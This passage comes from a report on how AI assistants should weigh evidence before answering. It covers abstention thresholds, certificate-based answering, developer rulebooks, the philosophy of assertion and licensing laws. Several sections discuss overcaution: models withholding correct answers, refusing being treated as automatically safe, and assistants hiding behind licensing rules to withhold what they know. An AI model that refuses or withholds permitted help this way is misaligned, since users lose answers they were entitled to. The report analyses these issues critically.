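When the penalty for an error was 100 points instead of 1, GPT-5 mini should have answered almost nothing, but it answered as often as before. It answered less often when declining earned 40 points, but it still answered more than two questions in five that it should have declined. Zong and colleagues conclude that answering is far more sensitive to the reward for declining than to the penalty for an error. This seems to conflict with Moon's tests, where raising the reward for declining from 0.5 to 0.9 had no effect. Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether declining earns anything than to how much it earns.

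This result is awkward for developers. A natural way to describe the stakes in a clinic is "Being wrong about a dose is a hundred times worse than saying nothing", but that part of the instruction seems to have the least effect on models.

The full I-CALM prompt adds five general principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." These principles contain no numbers, but adding them reduced the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered from 68% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were false from 42% to 36%. The principles made the model decline mainly where it would have been wrong. Asking the model to state its confidence also helped, because without that request it answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many correct answers. More than a third of its answers were still false under the full prompt, which does not come close to enforcing a threshold of 0.7.

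### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can't be relied on to apply a threshold, a separate program can do it. The model answers every question, and the program obtains a confidence score for each answer and shows the user only those that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown.

Moon built a simple version that shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model gives to "true". These raw probabilities are too high to use directly, and a threshold of 0.75 on them scored worse than declining every question. So Moon graded a set of answers and used the grades to convert each raw probability into the actual accuracy of answers with that probability. The table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged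 over the 12 checkpoints. The last two columns give the gain over declining every question, on the reward scale.

| Threshold | Answered, line | Answered, external | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, external | Gain, line | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

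The external threshold produces fewer and more accurate answers as it rises, as it should. Its advantage is clear at 0.5, where the models with the added line withheld many good answers. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. The gains at 0.9 look tiny partly because even a program that gave every right answer and withheld every wrong one would have gained only 0.047.

These results overstate how well the method works, because the grades came from the same set of questions as the test. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it allowed 29% of the answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than declining every question would have. PopQA has many questions about obscure people and works, so a raw figure that corresponded to 80% accuracy on TriviaQA probably corresponded to much lower accuracy on PopQA. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA,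 the conversion was too cautious, but this did less harm, and it still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5.

The same failure would occur if a developer tuned a legal assistant on common questions about tenancy and then opened it to questions about maritime law. Nothing in the program would show that a confidence of 0.75 no longer meant a 75% chance of being right. The developer would need graded answers from the new field. In one of Moon's tests on OLMo 3, 100 graded answers were too few to beat declining every question and 200 were enough, but those were trivia questions that software could grade against a list. A specialist would need some time to grade 200 answers about maritime law, and specialists might disagree about some of the grades.

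The quality of the confidence score also matters. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several scores on a model with 2 billion parameters. When they asked the model to rate its own answers, it used only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and the ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The average rating was close to the model's true accuracy, so the ratings looked well calibrated, but no threshold on them could filter out the errors.

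A small add-on that read the model's internal state did much better. Of the answers it scored above 0.5, 95% were correct, and these made up 76% of all the correct answers. But about 98% of the test answers came from a collection in which the model finds the answer in a supplied passage. On 164 questions about common misconceptions, where the model had to rely on its own knowledge, the add-on was only a little better than chance.

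An external threshold doesn't always beat a good prompt. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set so that both let through the same number of answers. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers let through by the threshold were false, compared with 36% for the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, an older open model, the prompt did better, with 52% false compared with 57% for the threshold.

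### Training a model to follow the threshold

A developer could also train the model to follow the number. Moon tried this on OLMo 3 with 2,276 trivia questions. For each question, the training examples showed the model answering or declining according to the external threshold, at both 0.5 and 0.9. Moon then tested the model on thresholds it had not seen in training.

The training had some effect, but the model did not learn the rule. It answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.75 or 0.9, as hoped, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered the most. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt undid the training, and the model went from answering 1% of the questions at 0.75 to more than 90%.

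Training on four thresholds instead of two fixed the first problem. The share of questions the model answered fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75. At two thresholds it had not seen, 0.4 and 0.6, it scored better than it would have by declining every question. But at 0.75 it did no better than that, and it still answered almost everything when asked for a short reply. An assistant that drops its standard of evidence when a user asks it to be brief would be unsafe in a clinic, where staff are often in a hurry.

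Moon trained the second version only once, with both more examples and more thresholds, so it isn't certain which change helped. The method worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on only two thresholds and still scored higher at 0.75 than it would have by declining everything. The failures on OLMo 3 therefore don't show that models can't learn to follow a stated threshold, and a larger model might well learn it more easily.

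All of these experiments used short factual questions with one accepted answer. Zong and colleagues open their paper with the example of a person who needs to know the deadline for an injury claim, but they test their prompt on trivia. In the medical test of GPT-5.5 described earlier, the model could answer "unknown" and rarely did, but nobody told it how heavily an error would count. An answer to a lawyer's question may also be partly right, or right in only one state, and a rule that scores answers as simply correct or wrong does not account for this.

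Training a model for a single threshold may be easier than teaching it to follow any threshold it is given. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to the one in the prompt, while models trained for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when the penalty for errors was high. Training for one penalty would suit a hospital's drug-information tool, whose developer can choose the penalty in advance. It would be less useful for a general assistant that answers both quiz teams and nurses, since they need different penalties.

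## Requiring grounds before a claim is made

Every method in the previous section depends on estimating how likely an answer is to be right. Some researchers propose instead that a system may make a claim only if it can show its grounds, which requires no such estimate. Newsrooms come close to this when they name the source of a disputed fact. The proposals go further by requiring that the grounds support the claim itself and that someone outside the system be able to check them.

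### Assert, deny or "Undetermined"

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes the strictest version of this requirement. It covers "high-stakes" domains, those where a system's answers can affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. In these domains, a system may say yes or no only with a certificate, a structured record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that someone may assert that a number with some property exists only if they have a way to produce one.

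Each question gets one of three statuses:

- **Licensed assertion:** an adequate certificate settles the question in favour of the claim, and none settles it against.
- **Licensed denial:** an adequate certificate settles the question against the claim, and none settles it in favour.
- **Undetermined:** neither side has an adequate certificate, or both do.

The statuses describe what the system is entitled to say, so a true claim can be "Undetermined". An adequate certificate has sources and calculations that an auditor can verify. It must also apply to the case at hand, since a genuine report about one oil lease proves nothing about another. Whether it settles the question depends on a standard declared in advance and on rules about who may demand a re-examination and what they may challenge. A system that returns "Undetermined" must give a reason, such as missing evidence, conflicting evidence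 or a search that ran out of time.

The rule also applies to hedged claims. According to Jülich, "it is likely that he took bribes" still works as a verdict, so it needs a certificate too.

### A corruption allegation

Jülich's example is a fictional cabinet secretary who leases government oil reserves on favourable terms, amid rumours that oil executives have given him loans and gifts. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he engaged in serious corruption. The declared standard divides the allegation into conditions that must all hold. The table shows the chatbot's grounds before and after a congressional committee publishes its report.

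| Condition | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | Official records | Official records |
| He awarded the leases | Official records | Official records |
| The terms were below market value | No adequate valuation | Valuation from subpoenaed documents |
| He received the payments | Incomplete records | Subpoenaed transfer records |
| They were worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000 | Between $760,000 and $840,000 |
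| He gave the terms in exchange for them | No official finding | The committee's finding |
| **Status** | Undetermined | Licensed assertion |

Before the report, the chatbot says it is not entitled to assert or deny serious corruption and lists what is missing. After the report, it asserts that the secretary's conduct meets the declared standard and attaches the certificate.

A citizen who accepts the committee's finding can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000 and on what grounds, because a different threshold could change the finding even if every document stayed the same. At $800,000, the threshold would fall within the range of the later estimate, and the answer would still be "Undetermined". At $1 million, these payments would be too small to count. A chatbot that reported only "92% likely to be corrupt" would have hidden the choice of threshold.

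Corruption is harder to disprove than to prove. One proven exchange establishes it, but disproving every recorded payment does not rule out an unrecorded one. An innocent secretary could therefore remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, and readers might take that as a hint of guilt. Jülich suggests that the chatbot should also rule on specific allegations that name one lease and one payment, because disproving any one condition would then refute the allegation.

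### What it costs to remove "Undetermined"

Jülich's "design lemma" concerns the promise that a system will give a certified yes or no to every question in its scope. A system that did so would be a method for settling all those questions with proof, so the promise cannot be kept where no such method exists.

Suppose a city's chatbot promises to say, with proof, whether each building has had an asbestos inspection. An inspection report proves that a building has had one, and a complete register that omits the building proves that it hasn't. If a fire destroyed the reports and register entries for some buildings, the chatbot has no proof either way. Its developer can let it answer without proof, have it treat a missing report as proof that no inspection took place, exclude those buildings, or have it return "Undetermined". Jülich defends the last option because the chatbot then neither invents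 an answer nor hides the hard cases.

The lemma follows almost directly from its definitions. It shows that a developer must give something up, but not how often the problem will arise or why a certificate should be necessary. It does help in interpreting statistics. If the share of "Undetermined" answers falls, the developer may have found the missing records or may just have excluded the difficult buildings.

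### Weakening the claim to fit the evidence

A less drastic option is to make a smaller claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) applies this idea to scientific claims made by or with AI systems. Evidence "licenses" a claim if it provides at least as much support as the claim requires. The support required and the support provided both depend on the domain, and the support provided also depends on the test or reviewer that judged the result. A proof that a trusted proof-checking program accepts can license a theorem without any experiment, while a successful test on cells in a dish can't license a claim about patients.

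Li calls the shortfall the claim–evidence gap:

gap = support the claim requires − support the evidence provides

If the gap is above zero, the claim is too strong for the evidence, and Li calls the excess "epistemic debt". Researchers can remove it by collecting more evidence, weakening the claim or narrowing its scope. They should also state the next stronger claim that the evidence does not support.

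One of Li's examples is Google's Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses. It suggested drugs that might be repurposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them acted against the cancer's cells in laboratory tests. Li grades claims from L0, a mere hypothesis, to L6, a finding ready for practical use. The laboratory tests support a claim at about L2, but "AI has discovered new leukaemia treatments" is at L6. An assistant that followed Li's rule might write:

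Co-Scientist suggested drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. These tests do not show that any of the drugs helps patients.

The second sentence prevents a misreading that "may" or "probably" would still allow. Li also applies the rule to what a headline or chart implies, since a careful sentence can still mislead under the heading "New leukaemia drugs".

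The subtraction is less exact than it looks. Li says each domain must choose its own way of scoring support, and offers no scores from real research. The only numerical results come from a simulation with invented settings, which Li presents as an illustration. The paired statement is useful without scoring, but an assistant should save it for claims that readers are likely to inflate. Adding one to every sentence would make answers longer, and readers tend to trust longer answers more than they should.

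### Whether a reliable system needs to show its grounds

Jülich argues that a chatbot should not be allowed to answer without a certificate, even if it is right 99% of the time, because reliability belongs to a whole class of answers and gives no ground for any particular one. The gatecrasher case in the section on courts depends on the same distinction. Jülich also argues that a chatbot's verdict reaches many people who will never contest it, and that those who want to must first work out what it was based on. Another argument is that a journalist can be held accountable for a false report, but there may be nobody to hold accountable when a machine gives the verdict.

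These arguments are strong for accusations. The secretary can't reply until he knows which payment he is supposed to have taken, and he can't learn that from a 99% success rate on other people's cases. The arguments are weaker when no one is accused. A hospital reasonably trusts a blood analyser because of its test record, though no doctor can inspect the grounds for a single reading. Outsiders can also check and dispute that record. Jülich partly accepts this, and allows a certificate to include a statistical guarantee if the declared rules specify how it supports the particular claim. Even so, the requirement is stricter than the usual philosophical norms of assertion.

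Jülich also cites an experiment on political searches in which signs such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. This result supports the view that checking afterwards is a weak safeguard, but it also suggests that few citizens would open a certificate. Most of the benefit would have to come from people with a reason to look, such as journalists, auditors and the accused. The airline's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had such a reason, which is why they found the fake cases.

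### Who sets the standard

Jülich leaves the $500,000 threshold to legal, democratic or professional bodies, and says a certificate can't make their choice legitimate. If the committee in the example were corrupt, its finding could still meet the declared standard, and the chatbot would repeat it with a certificate attached. The right to contest makes the chatbot's reliance on the committee visible, but it wouldn't reveal the corruption.

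Other designs have the same dependence. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines mathematically when an AI system may rely on a message, but whoever builds the application must supply the accepted facts, the rules on what each source can support, and the policy on what the system may do.

For some questions, a profession has already set the standards. Reviewers use GRADE to rate the body of evidence on a drug's effect, and Rule 11 defines what a lawyer's signature certifies. No profession has an agreed test for "serious corruption" in a politician. Jülich proposes that the system return "Undetermined" whenever nobody can defend a way of dividing the claim into conditions. A company that sells a general assistant would be tempted to write the missing standards itself. If it did, the public would be contesting the company's rules.

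### Evidence for each claim

A citation can be genuine and still not support the sentence it follows, as with some of the real cases in *Mata*. A list of sources at the end of an answer makes this hard to notice. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a record that links each claim to a specific piece of evidence and to the version of the source it came from. If the system could not assess something, it must record that and the reason, instead of entering a zero or a default score. Ozturk and Aydiner both belong to the organisation that develops the system, and they have planned but not yet run their main test, in which people would judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

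The version matters because evidence can go out of date. Alglave and Cousot describe an assistant that checks a woman's passport application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The assistant still has the successful check in its memory, but that check applies to the version before her edit.

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a claim-by-claim check on credit-card recommendations. One program calculated the best cards for a customer, and a language model explained the choice. A second program then rejected any claim that cited evidence, names or figures absent from the calculation, or the wrong type of evidence, such as a fee calculation to support a comparison between cards. It rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These are not error rates, because the program rejected "2400.0" where the calculation had "2400.00". It could also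 miss errors, because it checked the names and figures that the model listed for each claim, not the sentences themselves.

Whether a passage supports a sentence depends on meaning, so a person or a system has to judge it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proves mathematically that its gate blocks claims once the evidence against them reaches a set limit, but a language model decides what counts as such evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) combines the results of its checks using fixed rules, but acknowledges that a mistake in reviewing the evidence can still produce a wrong certificate. Jülich therefore wants an accountable reviewer, or a finding that an institution has published in structured form, to confirm what a source establishes. The expense would be hard to justify for anything but important claims.

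### How many answers would survive

Jülich accepts that the rule may lead to fewer definite answers, and considers the tradeoff worthwhile where the stakes are high. No field trial has shown how large the reduction would be. Jülich and Li offer proposals, and the available tests took place in the laboratory.

In those tests, the systems could still give most of their answers. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built a system that answers questions about tables only if a proof checker accepts a proof based on values the system has looked up. On 120 questions, it answered 84% correctly with one Claude model and 88% with another. It abstained on 2.5% and 5% respectively, and the first model also gave up on 4%. In 3.3% and 1.7% of cases, the model had translated the question wrongly, so even a valid proof would have answered a different question. In *LabourCrew* (2026),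 a system for labour law reached a definite opinion in 99.0% of cases when its designers restricted how it could obtain evidence, and in 97.8% without the restriction. Even in Gupta's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept about seven approved claims per explanation.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Ren's questions were unambiguous and came with a table that contained the answer, whereas the secretary's bank records would be harder to obtain.

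Models may also take a side when they have the option of answering that the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims from a dataset that labelled the evidence for each as conflicting. The instructions told the models to answer "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed and included worked examples, yet the models chose one side on 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked two of the models in a separate question whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had taken a side.

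A confidence threshold would not have solved this. In a related test with three older models, average confidence was 0.90 when they wrongly took a side and 0.93 when they correctly did so. A developer who wants "Undetermined" to work should therefore have a separate program apply the rule, as with the external thresholds in the previous section.

Ozturk and Aydiner also plan to count the supportable answers that a system withholds, because a system that declined every difficult question would never make an unsupported claim. Jülich adds that people with poor records may receive "Undetermined" more often than others. A benefits office with a legal deadline can't leave a claimant's case open, so it would need a rule, like a court's burden of proof, for deciding cases where the system finds no adequate grounds on either side.

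## Whether one honesty rule should cover every domain

Jülich's certificate rule applies only in high-stakes domains. A company with a general assistant can't separate its users so neatly, because one product serves quiz teams, nurses and tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, and neither is known to set a separate threshold for each field. Both expect more care where an error could do more harm, but leave the model to judge how much more.

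### What the developers ask for

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Care, another of the five values, includes following relevant professional norms. This could mean different standards for different fields, since reporters and doctors follow different norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

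A model could learn that judgment from difficult examples, but Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec called for more explicit warnings about uncertainty when a wrong answer could seriously harm the user. They set no figure for any field, and published accounts of the 2026 revision don't mention one.

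A business that builds on the model can change many of its rules. OpenAI (2025) ranked all instructions by authority in the October edition of its rulebook. Nobody can override the "root" rules. Below them come OpenAI's own system messages, then instructions from developers (the businesses), then those from users, and finally guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the revision. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules are still defaults that developers and users can change.

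The October 2025 edition had one rule for particular fields. On legal, medical and financial matters, the model should give information and a short disclaimer, but not the kind of definitive advice best left to a licensed professional. OpenAI placed this rule at the developer level, so a bank could switch it off for its own chatbot but the bank's customers could not. The rule changes the form of the answer without requiring the model to be surer of a medical fact than of a historical one.

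Businesses have less freedom to mislead. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as a violation because it hides the restriction. Under the same edition, the model should refuse rather than lie about confidential instructions, though it may lie as a last resort when even a refusal would reveal the secret.

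In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold beliefs with the confidence the evidence warrants, even when an official body disagrees, and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. Claude should almost never lie, and this includes white lies that most people think harmless. A business may give Claude another name, confine it to certain topics or have it withhold information, but may not turn it against users. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

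The constitution comes closer than the Spec to adopting professional standards. Its test is what a conscientious and competent professional would do in Claude's position, and it applies the same test to narrower roles. When Claude helps a journalist, for example, it should check sources as a good journalist would. Anthropic therefore has one rule on honesty and lets the amount of checking vary with the job. It does not explain how Claude should tell which job it is doing, or which profession's habits to follow when a journalist asks about a drug trial.

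### A rule for one sector

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has written an honesty principle for AI financial products. If finance needed its own standard of evidence, a text like this should contain it. The principle requires answers to be correct and "calibrated to reflect genuine uncertainty", which would suit a health app or a news service just as well. It also rules out hedging "when evidence strongly supports one conclusion", but does not define "strongly" or set a threshold.

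Most of the rules specific to finance deal with conflicts of interest, which a bank's chatbot has and an encyclopedia doesn't. An AI product may not invent urgency, exploit a customer's past losses to press a sale, or steer customers towards higher-margin products without telling them. It also needs a procedure for customers who are about to take a serious financial risk. Consumer Reports asks companies to disclose how they tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

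An assistant's threshold for evidence can vary only so far with the listener, because it should give equivalent answers to identical questions, whatever the customer's apparent identity, tone or preferences. An assistant that told a confident investor "this fund will beat inflation" and a nervous one "it probably will" would break that rule. It could still advise the two differently if one of them had debts to repay, because debts, unlike confidence, are facts about an investor's situation.

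### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The drug claim needs far more evidence because a mistake about it would be much worse.

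Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and that an error does more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold for acceptance could be right for all of them. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is a state of mind, and that a person can be in that state without accepting any claim about it.

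An assistant seems well placed to take Jeffrey's advice because it can attach a number to any sentence. OpenAI's revised Spec divides the labour in a similar way. Mowshowitz says the model's role is to warn people about what they may have overlooked and leave the choice to them.

Heather Douglas defended Rudner in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by examining the choices scientists make before they report a probability. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose 12 of 50 exposed rats have clear tumours, another 8 have doubtful ones, and 10 of 50 unexposed rats have clear ones. If a pathologist leaves out the doubtful tumours, the rate is 24% in exposed rats and 20% in unexposed rats. If she counts them, the rate in exposed rats is 40%. Either reading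 may be wrong, and the two mistakes harm different people. A regulator who receives only the final probability can't undo her choice about the doubtful slides.

An assistant makes many such choices before it states a figure. If a user asks whether a weedkiller causes cancer, the assistant has to decide which studies to search for, whether to trust the manufacturer's, and whether findings about farm workers apply to someone with a small garden. Its answer of "about 20%" depends on all of these decisions. On Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence is enough, but they can't count as evidence.

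That limit matters for assistants, because a rule based only on how much harm errors do can lead them to say things they think are false. In the clinic, the assistant is 70% sure that the red flesh of a yew berry is harmless and 30% sure that it is poisonous. A child may go untreated if it wrongly says "harmless", while the family loses an hour if it wrongly says "poisonous". Suppose the penalty for the second mistake is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. The threshold for asserting "poisonous" is then 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so under the scoring rule the assistant should assert a claim that it thinks is probably false. The nurse should act as if the berry might be poisonous, but the assistant can recommend that without saying that it is. A higher threshold for plain assertions is reasonable when the stakes are high, but even when they are low, the speaker should assert only what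 they think is true.

A single threshold for the whole clinic would be as coarse as a single threshold for a legal research tool, because a mistake about one of these claims does 90 times as much harm as a mistake about the other.

Jeffrey's objection about multiple uses applies more to the developer than to the assistant. A developer that sets one threshold for millions of conversations is like a scientist publishing for unknown readers. The assistant usually answers one person and can ask how they will use the answer.

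### Norms of assertion

Philosophers who study assertion mostly look for one rule that covers every field. Timothy Williamson's rule is that one may assert only what one knows. Under this rule, an assistant that is 70% sure the berry's flesh is harmless may not say flatly that it is, even at the quiz. It could say "I am 70% sure" instead, but that is also an assertion, so the assistant would have to know that too. A developer who has checked a few hundred similar answers and found 70% of them correct could supply that knowledge. Without such a record, the number is a guess. Rudner's answer to Jeffrey has more force against a program than against a person, because a program generates its stated confidence, and the number may not match how often it has been right.

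Jennifer Lackey (2007) requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim. In one of her examples, a teacher whose faith leads her to reject evolution still teaches it, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She does not believe what she says, so she can't know it, but Lackey thinks she has done nothing wrong. This standard fits an assistant rather well, because its developers can ask whether its evidence would make the claim reasonable to believe without settling whether a program has beliefs. The standard is harder to turn into a number, since some people would find it reasonable to believe a claim on 80% support and others would want 95%.

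One rule can also give different results in different settings. Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether someone knows something depends partly on what she stands to lose if she is wrong. If he is right, Williamson's norm lets the assistant assert less in the clinic than at the quiz. Many philosophers reject this, because it means a person can lose knowledge when the stakes rise even though her evidence stays the same. They would say that the assistant knows as much in the clinic as at the quiz, but should check again in the clinic. A developer would build nearly the same behaviour under either view.

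### A general duty to be truthful

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues introduced the idea of negligent falsehoods and proposed a general standard under which AI systems must avoid statements that are "unacceptably likely" to be false. They chose to judge statements rather than beliefs because outsiders can compare a statement with the facts but can't easily find out what a system believes.

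They also explain that the law punishes people for falsehood only in limited settings such as fraud, perjury and defamation, partly because policing everyday speech would be expensive and oppressive. A broader standard could be practical for AI, since checking a company's system may be much cheaper and a program has no private life to intrude on. They suggest that one kind of institution could certify systems before release and another could rule on complaints afterwards, but warn that whoever controls these bodies could use them to enforce a political orthodoxy.

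Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that existing duties of truth in European law are limited and tied to particular sectors. They are concerned about "careless speech", which includes plausible answers that leave out uncertainty or cite misleading sources. Its harm builds up over time. They propose legally requiring providers of both general and specialised models to reduce careless speech through open and democratic processes, so that companies do not decide alone what counts as true.

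Both proposals would cover every field, but neither implies a single threshold for all of them. "Unacceptably likely" could mean a 1% chance of error for a drug dose and 20% for a film's release date. Someone would still have to choose the figures, and a legislature has a better claim to do so than a company. If a law named a percentage, though, a court could not easily establish how likely a single past answer had been to be wrong.

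### Sorting questions by domain

One argument for varying the threshold is that some errors do more harm than others. People also rely on answers to different degrees. A hospital pharmacist who asks about a dose will usually check the reply against a reference book, while a parent who asks the same question may simply give the medicine. The product labelled "medical" could therefore safely offer more tentative answers than the general chatbot, because its users are better at catching mistakes. A developer that set a stricter standard for the professional tool than for everyday chat would have them the wrong way round.

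People ask chatbots many serious questions in everyday chat. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten health conversations happened outside normal clinic hours. Jülich would classify a domain as high-stakes by the foreseeable use of the answers, whatever the product is called, and would treat doubtful cases as high-stakes where harm is plausible. This approach could classify a large share of all questions to a general chatbot as high-stakes.

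The assistant could instead sort the questions itself, but it will make mistakes. Suppose a general chatbot receives 1,000 questions and has a 70% chance of answering each correctly. A wrong answer would be serious for 50 of the questions and minor for the other 950. When sorting, the chatbot misses 10 of the serious questions and wrongly flags 95 of the minor ones. The first column of totals uses the invented points from the table at the start of this report, where a wrong assertion loses 9 points when the stakes are high. In the last column, errors on serious questions are eleven times worse.

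| Policy | Total if a serious wrong assertion costs 9 | Total if it costs 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Assert everything | 280 | −1,070 |
| Hedge everything | 291 | 141 |
| Sort, then hedge the flagged questions | 355 | −35 |
| Sort, then decline the flagged questions | 322 | 52 |

Sorting does best in the first column. In the second, it loses a total of 290 points on the ten questions it misses, and hedging everything does best because it doesn't depend on recognising the serious cases. That result assumes users take every hedge seriously, which they are unlikely to do if every answer has one.

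Asking a question is often better than any of these policies. By asking "Has somebody eaten one?", the assistant could quickly tell the quiz team from the nurse. It can also write an answer that works for both. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec asks the model to cover the different possibilities when a request is ambiguous. For the yew berry, it could reply, "The red flesh is probably harmless, but the seed inside is very poisonous. If someone has eaten one, call a poisons centre now."

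Setting any threshold also requires judging whose losses count, and a company has a reason to get this wrong. A user harmed by a bad answer may sue, but users rarely sue when they are harmed because the assistant told them nothing. A developer that sets L by its own legal costs will therefore choose a higher threshold than its users would want. If the developer published the threshold, users could at least object to it.

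### The cost of silence

The scoring rule used so far gives declining a score of zero, as if silence did no harm. That is fair when the user can ask someone else. For a person who can't, let silence cost s points. Answering is then better when

p − (1 − p)L > −s, which rearranges to p > (L − s)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and s = 0, the threshold is 0.9. It falls to 0.8 if silence does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and to 0.6 if it does three times as much harm. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A threshold that suits a law firm would leave many of these people without any help.

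The calculation is inconclusive because a tenant without a lawyer has nobody to catch the assistant's mistakes, so her L may also be higher. A hedged answer is also more useful to her than a refusal, because she can act on an answer like "You probably have ten days to reply, but check the date on the summons or ring the court clerk."

Both developers recognise that refusing has drawbacks. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy a company's stock. OpenAI counts a reply as a violation if it only explains that the model isn't a licensed adviser. The approved reply also declines to give direct financial advice, but it adds that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to set out the case for and against the stock. OpenAI also relies partly on competition, expecting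 businesses that restrict their users too much to lose customers. That may work for shopping assistants, but people claiming benefits can't switch to another office.

### Answers reserved for licensed people

An assistant may also decline to answer because law or policy reserves the answer for licensed professionals, which has little to do with the quality of its evidence. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban would apply even to a chatbot that outperformed most therapists. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed clinician is giving the advice, but it doesn't ban the advice.

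Company policies draw similar lines. In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a professional was appropriately involved. Social media posts then claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical and legal questions. OpenAI denied this and said the model's behaviour had not changed.

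In its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", the Federal Trade Commission objected that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not make such claims without evidence. Better test results could have answered that complaint, but a chatbot cannot become a licensed therapist in Illinois by doing well on tests.

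The two reasons are easy to confuse because both can apply to the same sentence. In OpenAI's medical example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", a drop in blood pressure on standing, counts as a violation. It is a diagnosis, which the rule leaves to doctors, and it is poorly supported, since several conditions cause that symptom. Now suppose the user has measured her blood pressure several times, and the upper figure always falls by 30 points within three minutes of standing. The usual definition requires a fall of at least 20, so the evidence is now good. The assistant can tell her that her readings meet the definition and that a doctor should look for the cause. If it still replied that "dizziness can have many possible causes", it would be using a rule about who may diagnose to withhold what it knows.

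An assistant that declines to answer should therefore tell the user whether it lacks evidence or the law reserves the answer for a licensed professional. If it lacks evidence, she can supply the missing information or look for a better source. If the law reserves the answer, more evidence won't help, and she needs the name of a clinic or a legal aid office. "I can't help with that" doesn't tell her whether nobody knows the answer or a local professional could give it to her that day.

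## Auditing a stated standard

A company can publish a standard or advertise an error rate for its assistant without meeting it, and its customers usually can't tell. In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over its advertised error rate. The company's software summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals had been using it.

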